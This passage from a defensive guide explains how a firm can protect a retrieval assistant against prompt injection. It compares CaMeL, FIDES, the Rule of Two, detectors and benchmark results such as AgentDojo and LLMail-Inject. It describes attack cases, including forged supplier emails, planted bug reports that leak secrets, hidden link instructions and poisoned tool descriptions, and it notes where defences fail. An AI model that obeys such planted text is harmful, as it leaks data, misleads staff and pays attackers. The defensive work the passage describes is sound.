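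## Choosing an architecture that meets the objectives

The narrower supplier feature is safer because it has no permission to change an account. The firm can apply the same idea to the whole assistant before considering any special defence. Four of the firm's six objectives are invariants, which have to hold even when the model follows planted instructions. The simplest way to meet them is often to remove the source, channel or tool that an attack would need.

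### Removing parts and splitting the assistant

For each row of its map, the team can ask which questions the assistant would answer less well if that row were removed. Staff don't need images from outside servers, so the team can remove those at once. The refund tool's daily limit of 20 is a little above the usual number of automatic refunds, so if staff need three minutes to issue each refund by hand, the tool saves the firm about an hour a day. The managers can weigh that hour against the cost of building and maintaining the payment checks.

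Support agents need the mailbox all day, but other staff rarely do, so the firm can split the assistant in two instead of removing the mailbox. One assistant, open to all staff, searches the wiki and the file store. The other, open only to support agents, searches the mailbox and the returns policy. A stranger's email can then reach only the support assistant, which has no access to the contracts and salary files in the file store.

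The split works only if no text passes between the two assistants, so each needs its own index, memory and credentials. If the support assistant saved case notes to the wiki, the staff assistant could later retrieve text written by a stranger. An employee can also undo the split by pasting a customer's email into the staff assistant.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for how much to remove. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

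- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act unless a person approves its actions or the developers have another reliable way to validate them. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but property C also covers actions that leak no data, such as issuing a refund.

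Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that a spam message could instruct to forward the user's inbox. Its developers could remove untrusted input (A) by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove access to private data (B). Or they could restrict external communication (C) by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change which of these capabilities it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

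The firm's original assistant has all three properties. After the split, the staff assistant has only A and B, because its file store contains both suppliers' brochures and confidential files, and it needs no tools. The support assistant still has all three, since customers' messages are also private data, so its emails and refunds need approval or a check in code.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels every combination of two properties "Safe". That label is too generous, because an assistant with A and C but no private data could still follow a stranger's instructions and send a thousand abusive emails from the firm's address. One with A and B could give the accounts department a thief's bank details. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an answer, which it lists among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection,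 but such misinformation could cost the firm a whole supplier payment.

Evoke Security (2025) objects that human approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". This is too strong, because volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused about three-quarters of unsafe requests when they had the best prompt. But Evoke is right that an approval click alone can't support an invariant.

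The rule also requires the team to classify each input as trustworthy or not, which is hard for a wiki with 300 editors. The firm's objectives are more precise because they name who may influence what. The team can use the rule in an early design review to find assistants that need more work, and then check the design against the objectives.

### Design patterns for reading untrusted text

An assistant that has to read untrusted text can still be designed to keep that text from controlling its tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this, each of which gives up some of the flexibility of a general-purpose agent.

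| Pattern | What it forbids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and may not see their results | It can open the returns page but can't answer a question from it |
| Plan then execute | Nothing may add a tool call after reading begins | The assistant can't choose its next step from what it finds |
| Map-reduce | No document may affect how the model reads another | Each document has to fit a form chosen in advance |
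| Dual LLM | The model that holds the tools may not see untrusted text | That model has to plan around values it can't read |
| Code then execute | Nothing may run outside a program written from the request | The program has to anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The user's wording may not affect the final answer | The answer may miss details of the question |

The action selector is of little use for answering questions from documents, and context minimisation mainly protects against malicious users. The other four patterns suit retrieval better.

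Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her manager. In a plan-then-execute design, the model decides to read the calendar and then email the manager's address before the application opens the calendar. Text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the email says. Fixing which tools the assistant uses, but not the values passed to them, can be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive.

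A fixed plan barely limits the assistant when the question already determines the search. To answer "How long is the refund period?", the assistant needs only the returns page. "Find out why this order is late and fix it" is much harder to plan in advance, because the right action depends on what the assistant finds.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The quarantined model's results go into named variables. The privileged model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its value, and ordinary code fills in the value when the tool runs.

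The quarantined model can still follow planted instructions. If it drafts a reply from a customer's email and a confidential contract, the email could make it hide part of the contract in the draft, and the privileged model would then send the draft without reading it. The firm should therefore give the quarantined model only documents that the reply's recipient may read.

Map-reduce can help with supplier comparisons. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to product reviews. A model reads each review alone and scores it in fixed categories, and the application then combines the scores. A dishonest review can raise its own product's scores in every category, but it can't lower a rival's. The firm could similarly extract the price, delivery time and warranty from each brochure separately and use code to rank the suppliers. A supplier could still lie about its delivery times, and buyers couldn't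 compare suppliers on qualities that nobody had listed.

### CaMeL, step by step

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use ten case studies to argue for the patterns. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a working system that combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns and labels the data. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as an exception after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

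Suppose an account manager at the firm asks the assistant to send the delivery dates in a customer's contract to the address in that customer's latest email. Following the account of CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the request would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model receives the request and the list of tools, but no documents. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address, fetches the contract, extracts the dates and sends them.

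2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.

3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. It handles the contract in the same way.

4. The interpreter stores each value with labels. The address carries a label showing that it came from an outsider's email, and the dates carry the contract's list of permitted readers.

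5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that checks the labels. If the address doesn't belong to a permitted reader of the contract, the interpreter can block the email or, as TechSpot explains, ask the user to confirm it.

If an attacker forged the customer's email and put in another address, the dual LLM pattern alone would send the dates to the attacker. The label check prevents this. The attacker also can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before the interpreter opened the email.

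This protection makes the assistant slower. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, and noted that CaMeL's programs are typically longer than ordinary tool calls. The privileged model also has to write correct code for documents it has never seen.

### FIDES and information-flow control

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES at Microsoft. It uses similar labels but lets the model plan one step at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label that lists its permitted readers. Combining two pieces keeps the lower trust and only the shared readers, as in the firm's own rules for sources. For a trusted file and an untrusted email, this might give

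$$(T,\{\text{Ana, Ben, Chloe}\}) \sqcup (U,\{\text{Ben, Chloe, Dan}\}) = (U,\{\text{Ben, Chloe}\}).$$

Before each tool call, ordinary code applies two policies. A consequential action may run only if its label is trusted, and data may go only to recipients on its list of readers.

With trust labels alone, the first untrusted email would make the whole context untrusted and block every consequential action after it. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then pass the variable to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or read its contents, which makes the context untrusted.

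Suppose a support agent asks the assistant to file a refund request if a customer's email asks for one. The planner has the quarantined model read the email and restricts its output to "yes" or "no". The planner then reads the answer, and the firm's policy can allow it to continue because a yes-or-no answer is too small to carry an instruction. The customer can turn a "no" into a "yes" only by asking for a refund, which any customer may do.

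FIDES tracks data the assistant copies, but not everything someone could infer from the assistant's actions. If the assistant emails a customer only when a contract contains a penalty clause, the email reveals that the clause exists. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block too many ordinary tasks.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It pairs ordinary user tasks with attacks planted in the data. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and also measured task completion with OpenAI's o1. The completion rates below are simple averages over the four settings, from runs without attacks.

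| Design | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES without its checks | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES with its checks | 0 | 50% | 61% |

Tool filtering, which selects the necessary tools at the start and removes the rest, left 20 successful attacks. FIDES without its checks allowed about as many, because its planner could still reveal a variable's contents and then act on them. A simpler version, whose planner could neither reveal a variable nor query a quarantined model about it, stopped every attack even without checks, but it completed fewer than half the tasks with GPT-4o and only 18% with o1. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with o1 completes 16% more tasks than the basic design, which is an ordinary agent under the same checks. Its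 completion rate was 23 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent.

Some of those failures are what a security team would want. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the checks should prevent. But passing the checks doesn't guarantee that an action is sensible. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious from the amount alone, without reading the hidden description, and changed the password. This broke no policy, because the agent had used only trusted data.

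The attack results also depend on labels that a company would have to assign itself. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so no attack in the test could come through a field they had wrongly labelled trusted. Their payment policy checked whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to pay, but not whether it had supplied the amount or the recipient, which the company would also need to check.

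*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering or two defences that change the prompt, at a comparatively modest cost in completed tasks. The cost was much higher when Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran it on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. They compared CaMeL with three other published defences and their own design, CapLite:

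| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks in 13,935 attempts | Tasks completed without attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tool calls only | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy of allowed calls | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned calls | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
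| CapLite | A plan that fixed rules check | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Small models often wrote programs that CaMeL couldn't run. With one model, this happened in 68% of attempts, so both the tasks and the attacks failed. When the model wrote the policy, as in Progent, its mistakes let attacks through. A larger model didn't solve this. In the Qwen3 family, attacks on Progent succeeded 3.0% of the time with the smallest model and 14.2% with the largest. The firm's developers should therefore write its security policies themselves.

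In CapLite, the model commits to every action that changes something before it reads any data. Ordinary code then allows an action only if each recipient, amount, identifier and web address appears in the user's request. If a needed value appears only in a document, the system asks the user to confirm it. A support agent would therefore have to type or confirm the order number, a small inconvenience that prevents text in an email from determining it. Xu and colleagues tested their own design, and most of the tasks it failed were too hard for the small models to plan.

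### Successors and early deployment

Other designs from 2026 extend CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers multi-agent systems, where an injection that one agent reads in a database can pass to another. *CaMeLoT* checks a plan before it runs using temporal logic, a formal way to state what must happen and in what order.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature. Its example is an agent that sorts public bug reports. An attacker plants a report instructing the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so makes its context private. Because the comment tool accepts only public data, the framework then blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. Microsoft has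 also described prototypes built on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant.

The released version has a risky default, because it treats any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the firm forgot to label its mailbox, every stranger's email would count as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse the default. Until it does, the firm should make its own code reject any source without a label.

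### Why a safe action can follow a false answer

Microsoft advises developers to keep ordinary tool calls, without FIDES, if the worst case is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". For a retrieval assistant, a wrong answer may be the main danger. Suppose someone in accounts asks whether a supplier has changed its bank details. The planner searches the mailbox, the quarantined model reads a forged email, and the answer page displays the thief's account number. Every check passes because the assistant calls no forbidden tool and sends no data to the wrong person.

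The AgentDojo results exclude this kind of harm. One of the benchmark's attacks tries to make the assistant recommend a particular place to visit. Costa and colleagues don't count this as a real injection and write that FIDES doesn't protect against it, since it changes only the text. Xu and colleagues leave out 20 of AgentDojo's 949 combinations of task and attack because the attacker only wants to add a sentence to the answer, which CapLite doesn't defend against. The zeros in both tables therefore don't measure whether the answers were true.

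Labels can still help with a few important facts. FIDES normally checks tool calls, not replies, but Costa and colleagues note that it could run the same check on replies. The firm could require any account number on the page to carry the finance register's label. For other answers, the page could mark statements from strangers' emails as unverified. Blocking all such statements would make the support assistant useless, because its job is to report what customers wrote.

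### Marking, detectors and training

Where no check in code can rule out a harm, the firm can still make attacks less likely to succeed. Marking, also called spotlighting, uses delimiters or an encoding to show the model which text is untrusted. It is easy to add and needs no access to the model's internals, but Russinovich points out that it works only until an attacker finds wording that gets around it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got around similar defences.

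Detectors look for injected instructions in text before the model reads it, or for signs of them in the model's answer. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* combines both kinds of detector with marking text by its source. In the paper's tests on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, this combination cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single layer left it at 38.6%. The combined system added about 61 milliseconds per answer and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples.

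At that rate, the firm would flag about 240 genuine messages a month while looking for around five planted ones, and staff would soon stop reading the warnings. Dropping every flagged message would mean ignoring genuine customers, so the firm could instead keep flagged messages out of automatic refund requests and let agents read them as usual.

Training can make a model more resistant to prompt injection, and OpenAI and Anthropic report large improvements in their own models. Russinovich reports similar gains from adjusting a model's internal state. Across five open-weight models, his method cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. On the two models Russinovich tested most thoroughly, an attacker who adapted to the defence still succeeded about 18% of the time, down from around 70%. Only one of the defences he compared fully stopped attacks that change a value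 in a legitimate tool call, and it involved retraining the model.

Because the firm rents its model, it can only choose one that resists prompt injection and add marking or detectors around it. These measures can help the firm meet its rate targets, but they can't enforce an invariant.

### Matching the objectives to the architectures

The table shows how these findings apply to the firm's six objectives. A purpose-built check, such as the permission filter on searches, is ordinary code written for one objective.

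| Objective | Removing a part | Fixed plan | Flow control, as in CaMeL or FIDES | Marking, detectors, training | Purpose-built check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted files | Meets, if the index omits them | Does not address | Does not address, unless it checks replies | Does not address | Meets, by filtering searches by permission |
| Text leaving the firm | Meets, if every outbound channel closes | Reduces | Meets, if it covers every channel | Reduces | Meets, by holding each message for a person and blocking outside addresses |
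| Account numbers | Reduces | Does not address | Does not address, unless it checks replies | Reduces, for instructions but not false claims | Meets, by copying the number from the register |
| Refund money | Meets, without the refund tool | Reduces | Meets, if it checks values as well as calls | Reduces | Meets, by checking the firm's own records |
| Supplier comparisons | Reduces, without brochures | Does not address | Does not address | Reduces, for instructions but not false claims | Reduces, by comparing fixed fields |
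| False refund cases | Meets, without the mailbox | Does not address | Does not address | Reduces | Reduces, by checking order records |

Purpose-built checks can meet all four invariants, so the firm can launch a safe assistant without flow control, which reliably meets only two. Flow control is worth adding when employees make so many different requests that developers can't write a separate check for each. An assistant that sends many kinds of documents to many different people would need it much more than one that answers questions and requests refunds.

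### Redesigning the firm's assistant

The firm has three realistic options, and all of them need the permission filter and the account-number check.

| | Read-only assistant | Two assistants | One assistant with flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Wiki, file store and mailbox | Wiki and file store for all staff; mailbox, returns policy and orders for support | Wiki, file store and mailbox |
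| Actions | None | Support can draft replies and request refunds | Email and refunds, where labels allow |
| Can a stranger's email reach a contract? | Yes, but no outbound channel is open | No, unless someone copies it across | Yes, but labels limit where the text can go |
| Who may get false answers from the mailbox? | Any employee | Support agents | Any employee |
| Main cost | Agents send emails and issue refunds by hand | Agents have to ask the other assistant about contracts | Labels for every source, slower answers and more failed tasks |

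The read-only assistant is the easiest to secure, and it adds only about an hour of manual refunds a day plus the time agents spend sending emails. However, a stranger's email can still influence its answers to all 2,000 staff. Flow control has the same weakness and relies on software that Microsoft still calls experimental.

The firm should build two assistants, one for support agents and one for all other staff. If it has 50 support agents, the split keeps strangers' emails out of the answers that the other 1,950 employees receive, including everyone in accounts. The staff assistant has no tools, but suppliers' brochures in the file store can still contain planted text, so its outbound channels also need to be closed.

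When a support agent asks about a return, the new support assistant works as follows:

1. Ordinary code takes the order number from the case on the agent's screen and fetches the order record and the returns page.

2. The model explains the policy before it sees the customer's email, and the answer page shows this explanation separately.

3. A quarantined model reads the email and fills in a form with fixed choices, such as "wrong size" or "damaged".

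4. The payment service checks the order and the warehouse record. It pays the refund if they settle the case, and otherwise passes the case to the agent.

5. If the customer needs a reply, the model drafts it from the email and the public returns policy, and the agent sends it herself.

A customer can still lie about a damaged coat, so the objective for false refund cases remains a target rate. The form keeps instructions and self-praise in the email from reaching the model that prepares the case, but the agent has to judge whether the claim is true.

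The new design also fills in the cells that the original map marked "nothing yet":

| Part of the map | Check in the new design |
|---|---|
| Search index | Each assistant has its own index and searches it with the employee's permissions |
| Text in the mailbox | Anyone can still write to it, but only the support assistant reads it |
| Memory | Code stores only choices from a fixed list, such as language |
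| Replies from outside services | Code reads only fixed fields, such as "paid" or "rejected" |
| Links | Code creates them, and only to the firm's own wiki and files |
| Images | The page loads only images stored on the firm's server |
| Email recipients | The agent sees and approves each address |

The firm should reconsider flow control if support agents often need contracts. To find out, agents can record for a month how many of their questions require a restricted file. If one in fifty does, asking the staff assistant separately is a minor nuisance. If half do, agents will start pasting contract text into the support assistant, which would put confidential text and strangers' emails back into one context without labels. The firm would then do better to give the support assistant access to the contracts under flow control and accept that it will complete fewer tasks.

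## Testing the objectives before and after launch

The firm's redesigned assistants must meet four invariants and two rate targets. Testers verify the invariants by checking the code around the model, since good behaviour by the model is no evidence that the code works. They test the rate targets by measuring the model's behaviour over many attempts.

### Testing invariants without the model

A tester can easily simulate David C's worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the tools, by replacing the model with a short script that ignores its context and always requests the forbidden action. If the surrounding code refuses every time, the invariant doesn't depend on the model.

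| Invariant | What the tester tries | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted files | Searching from a warehouse worker's test account with sentences copied from the salary file | The search returns no passage from the file |
| Text leaving the firm | Having the script put a marked sentence in images, links and email drafts | Nothing reaches the tester's outside server or mailbox unless a person approves it |
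| Account numbers | Having the script give a false number in digits, with spaces and in words | The page shows only the number in the supplier register |
| Refund money | Having the script request a second refund, another customer's order and €201 | The payment service refuses, or passes the case to an agent |

Using the real model would make this a worse test, because if it refused to leak in 99 runs out of 100, the code that checks image addresses would rarely have anything to block. A gap like the one in the link filter that EchoLeak bypassed could then go unnoticed. A script costs almost nothing to run, so the team can try thousands of variations after every software change and fail the test if any of them leaks data.

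A test can also pass because it is broken. If the script's requests never reach the payment service, the service will pay nothing and the attack will appear to have been blocked. The tester should therefore switch off each check in a test copy and confirm that the attack then works. She should also send a legitimate refund request, since a service that refuses everything would pass too.

For the restricted files, she has to inspect the context as well as the answer. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, record whether a forbidden secret or action is still visible to the model before it writes anything. If $q$ is the share of runs in which it is visible, the overall rate of violations is

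$$R = q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{closed}},$$

where $p_{\text{open}}$ and $p_{\text{closed}}$ are the violation rates with the secret visible and removed. A warning in the prompt can lower $p_{\text{open}}$ but leaves $q$ at 1. If the salary file enters the warehouse worker's context and the model politely declines to quote it, $R$ may be zero in the test, but the firm's invariant has already failed. Alpay and Alpay tried their method only on two very small models, so their measured rates say little about the model the firm rents, but the distinction applies to any model.

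### Measuring each objective separately

To test a rate target, the tester runs the real model and counts successful attacks, so she first has to define success. The best definitions name an observable event. A theft succeeds if a marked secret reaches a server the tester controls. A false claim succeeds if the assistant answers "How long is the refund period?" with the planted answer, ninety days. An attack on a tool succeeds if the payment service receives the order number from the attacker's email.

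The firm's two rate targets need the same treatment. A false refund case counts when it appears on an agent's screen. A supplier's planted text counts when it changes which supplier comes first, but a ranking can also change between two runs with no planted text. Alpay and Alpay account for this by pairing each attack with a harmless version of the same text and subtracting the harmless version's rate from the attack's rate.

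Using another model as the judge saves time, but its verdict can differ from what happened in the system. *INFUSE* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted some of an injection's framing while working on a database. The judging model classified the run as compromised, but a check of the system found no altered credentials, stolen data or changes made for the attacker. For a connected system, that check should determine the test result. The judge's verdict is still worth recording as a near miss, because the next attempt might go further.

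Answers are harder to score because no system state changes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user asked an agent to book one hotel while planted text in the reviews promoted another. The agent booked the right hotel and quoted the reviews, and the benchmark's text search counted the quotation as a successful attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) instead uses a judging model to look for signs that the answer followed the injection, such as links or contact details that only the injection requested. The judge must support each positive verdict with a quotation. Because it also reads the attacker's text, the benchmark instructs it that nothing in that text can change the scoring rules. A person should still read a sample of the verdicts.

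Common quality tools don't fill this gap. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) points out that RAGAS and ARES, two frameworks for scoring retrieval systems, measure whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text. An assistant that faithfully repeats a planted refund period would score well.

### Why one combined rate misleads

Suppose the tester makes 100 attempts at each kind of harm, then repeats the test on a new version of the assistant:

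| Attacker's goal | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Send out a marked secret | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Plant a false answer | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Change the order in a refund request | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| All attempts combined | 10% | 5% |

The combined attack success rate has halved, but the new version leaks documents and the old one didn't. The combined rate also depends on how many times the tester attempted each goal. Similarly, Russinovich separates attacks that choose a tool from those that change a value, because his defence affected them differently.

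It also helps to record how far each attempt got. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which entrants wrote emails to make a simulated assistant send a message. In the first phase, the assistant retrieved about 362,000 of 371,000 submissions, and 180,000 of those escaped the defences' detectors. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails triggered the email tool, and 3,000 got both the recipient and the content right. Another 34,000 emails triggered the tool but were caught by a detector. A team that saw only the final success rate of less than 1% might conclude that the model was resisting well and remove the detectors, which were catching most of the emails that triggered the tool.

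### Measuring usefulness as well

An assistant can avoid leaking a contract by refusing every request, so *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. One detector tested in the paper stopped many attacks but raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Russinovich also rejects a zero attack success rate if the model achieves it by refusing to act.

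The firm can build its own usefulness test from a few hundred past questions whose answers staff have checked, and from genuine refund cases. Some of the emails should contain reasonable requests, such as "please ring before you deliver", because an assistant that ignored every request in a customer's email would resist injection well but be of little help to a support agent. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes helpful third-party instructions for the same reason.

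Testers should add planted text to an email without removing anything the task needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found AgentDojo cases that broke this rule. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the injection had replaced the bill's contents. No agent could have completed that task, however well it resisted the attack.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose 300 planted emails all fail to produce a false refund case. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. After $n$ independent attempts with no success, the upper bound is

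$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To support the firm's 2% target for false refund cases, she needs 149 attempts with no successes, or 236 with at most one. The target for supplier comparisons is 5%, and 300 comparisons would support it if the planted text changed the winner in no more than eight. Eight in 300 is 2.7%, so an assistant has to do clearly better than its target before a test of this size can confirm that it meets it.

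The attempts have to be independent. If the tester sends ten different emails 30 times each, and each email either always works or always fails, she has made only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 26% rather than 1%.

Even a well-chosen sample of attacks supports claims only about similar attacks, so the firm also needs adaptive testers, who know the defences and revise their text after each failure. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' competition, teams that eventually got past a text classifier failed an average of 89 times before their first success, and those that got past a language model used as a judge failed an average of 506 times. A few very persistent teams raised these averages, but the results show that an attacker may still succeed after 300 failures. The competition's emails were also harder to resist than earlier tests. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist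 injection, let through fewer than 5% of attacks on older benchmarks but 32% of those replayed from the competition.

The firm might give two testers the design documents, a copy of the system and a week. Their success rate per email would mean little, because it depends on how many poor drafts they send. Abdelnabi and colleagues instead report the share of teams that eventually succeeded, which counts each team once. The firm has too few testers for a reliable percentage, so it should record how long each tester took to succeed. It should also treat any email that works as a fault to fix, because anyone could send it again.

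Between these exercises, software can write new attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compose 500 emails using techniques from the competition. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 had no chance to revise the emails, so these figures don't show how well an automated attacker could do.

### What public benchmarks leave out

Public benchmarks provide attacks and scoring methods that the firm can reuse, but most cover only one or two of the three harms.

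AgentDojo mainly tests tool actions, such as sending a security code to an attacker or paying the wrong account. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, ordinary code then checks whether the action happened. The benchmark puts the planted text where the agent will come across it during its task, so it doesn't test whether a search would find that text. It also includes the planted travel recommendation described earlier. *AgentSentry* (2026) shows that this attack is hard to detect because the agent makes the tool calls that a legitimate hotel search would need, and the attack appears only in the final answer.

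LLMail-Inject tests retrieval in two of its four levels. The attacker always aims to make the assistant send an email, which in the hardest level must contain a confidential profit forecast. None of the attacks aims to mislead the user.

Benchmarks for retrieval systems tend to have the opposite gap. The poisoning benchmark by Zhang and colleagues measures false and blocked answers. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) summarises SafeRAG, which covers noise, conflicting passages, soft advertising and denial of service. The advertising test most closely matches the firm's objective for supplier comparisons. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers users who try to copy the corpus by asking questions.

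In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) took exam questions in 57 subjects, wrote a reference document for each, and corrupted the documents in four ways at three levels of severity. A small Llama model answered 98.6% of the questions correctly with clean documents, 42.3% with no documents, and 27% with documents containing false facts. Errors that changed the meaning did much more harm than mistyped numbers or irrelevant filler.

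This is a useful test of false claims that contain no instructions, but nobody designed the errors to defeat a particular assistant. The questions are also multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to written summaries. BrowseSafe++, by contrast, scores whether the assistant obeys an injected instruction, so it could miss an answer that only repeats a false claim.

| Benchmark | Document confidentiality | Answer integrity | Connected systems |
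|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Data sent out through tools | Very little | Yes |
| LLMail-Inject | One level | No | Sending email only |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| SafeRAG | No | Yes | No |
| RAGStress | No | Errors, but not deliberate attacks | No |
| Knowledge extraction | Yes, through users' questions | No | No |
| AgentSecBench | A marked secret | Planted instructions, but not false claims | Choice of a forbidden action |

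AgentSecBench comes closest to covering all three, although its tests are simple. No public benchmark can check the firm's own permission lists or refund rules, so a good score cannot replace the script tests.

### Monitoring after launch

Once the assistants are in use, the firm needs records that connect each result to its sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that an ordinary log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from that page. For every answer, the firm should store the identifiers and versions of the passages in the context. For every tool call, it should store the source of each value, for example that the order number came from the case on the agent's screen. The firm's own code supplies most of these values, so it can record their origin reliably. To trace text the model wrote, investigators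 can remove a suspect passage from the context and ask the question again, as Dahal and Xiong did.

David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may be detectable. The most useful alerts are for events that should never occur in normal work. The support assistant has no reason to request an image from an outside server, so the firm should investigate even one blocked request. Refused refunds are common because customers often ask too late, so the firm should look instead for several unusual refusals linked to one sender.

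Marked documents can reveal failures that nobody reports. The firm can index a fake salary file that no employee has permission to read and put a unique string in it. If that string appears in the assistant's context, the permission filter has failed. Not finding the string proves less because, as Alpay and Alpay note, a model can leak a secret in a paraphrase that a search for the exact string will miss.

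None of these alerts would catch an attack that changes only an answer. In guidance from March 2026, Microsoft describes a finance analyst who asks an AI tool to summarise a news article. The article's link contains a hidden instruction after a # sign to make the summary highly negative, and the tool copies it into its prompt. The model calls no tool and no data leaves the company. To catch such attacks on its most important facts, the firm can ask both assistants a fixed set of questions every night, such as how long the refund period is, and raise an alert if an answer changes when its approved source hasn't.

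When someone finds a poisoned email, deleting it from the mailbox isn't enough. The firm should:

1. Keep a copy for investigators where no assistant can search it.
2. Remove the email's passages from the search index, along with similar messages from the same sender.
3. Delete any memory entries, saved summaries or wiki pages that drew on it.
4. Use the answer records to find the employees who saw affected answers, tell them, and reverse any refunds that followed.
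5. Ask the affected questions again, then add the email to the fixed test set.

Backups need the same cleaning, or restoring last night's index will bring the email back. The firm's assistant stores only choices from a fixed list in its memory, so the memory should not need cleaning, but an assistant with free-text memory needs to record which source led to each note. Xu and colleagues recommend testing whether planted text survives into later sessions. The firm can do this before launch by planting a harmless falsehood, removing it by the steps above, and asking the assistant about it in a new conversation.

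### When to reopen the threat model

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. These changes should send the team back to the map:

- **A new source**, or a change in who can write to an existing one. The team has to work out again who can influence each answer and who may read it.
- **A new tool**, or new permissions for an old one. The script tests need to include it, and its description also enters the context.
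- **A new output format**, such as charts or formatted email. It may open an outbound channel.
- **A new model**, including an update the supplier makes without asking. The rate targets have to be measured again.
- **New users**, such as contractors or customers. They may be entitled to read much less than staff.
- **An incident or a newly published attack** that the existing tests wouldn't have caught.

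Changes to models and tools can interact. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by putting the same malicious text in either a tool's output or its description. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was safer when the text was in the output was less safe when it was in the description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description, while attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% and 6.8% of the time, respectively. A firm that chose its model by testing it with malicious emails could therefore have chosen the less safe one for a new tool whose description an outsider writes.

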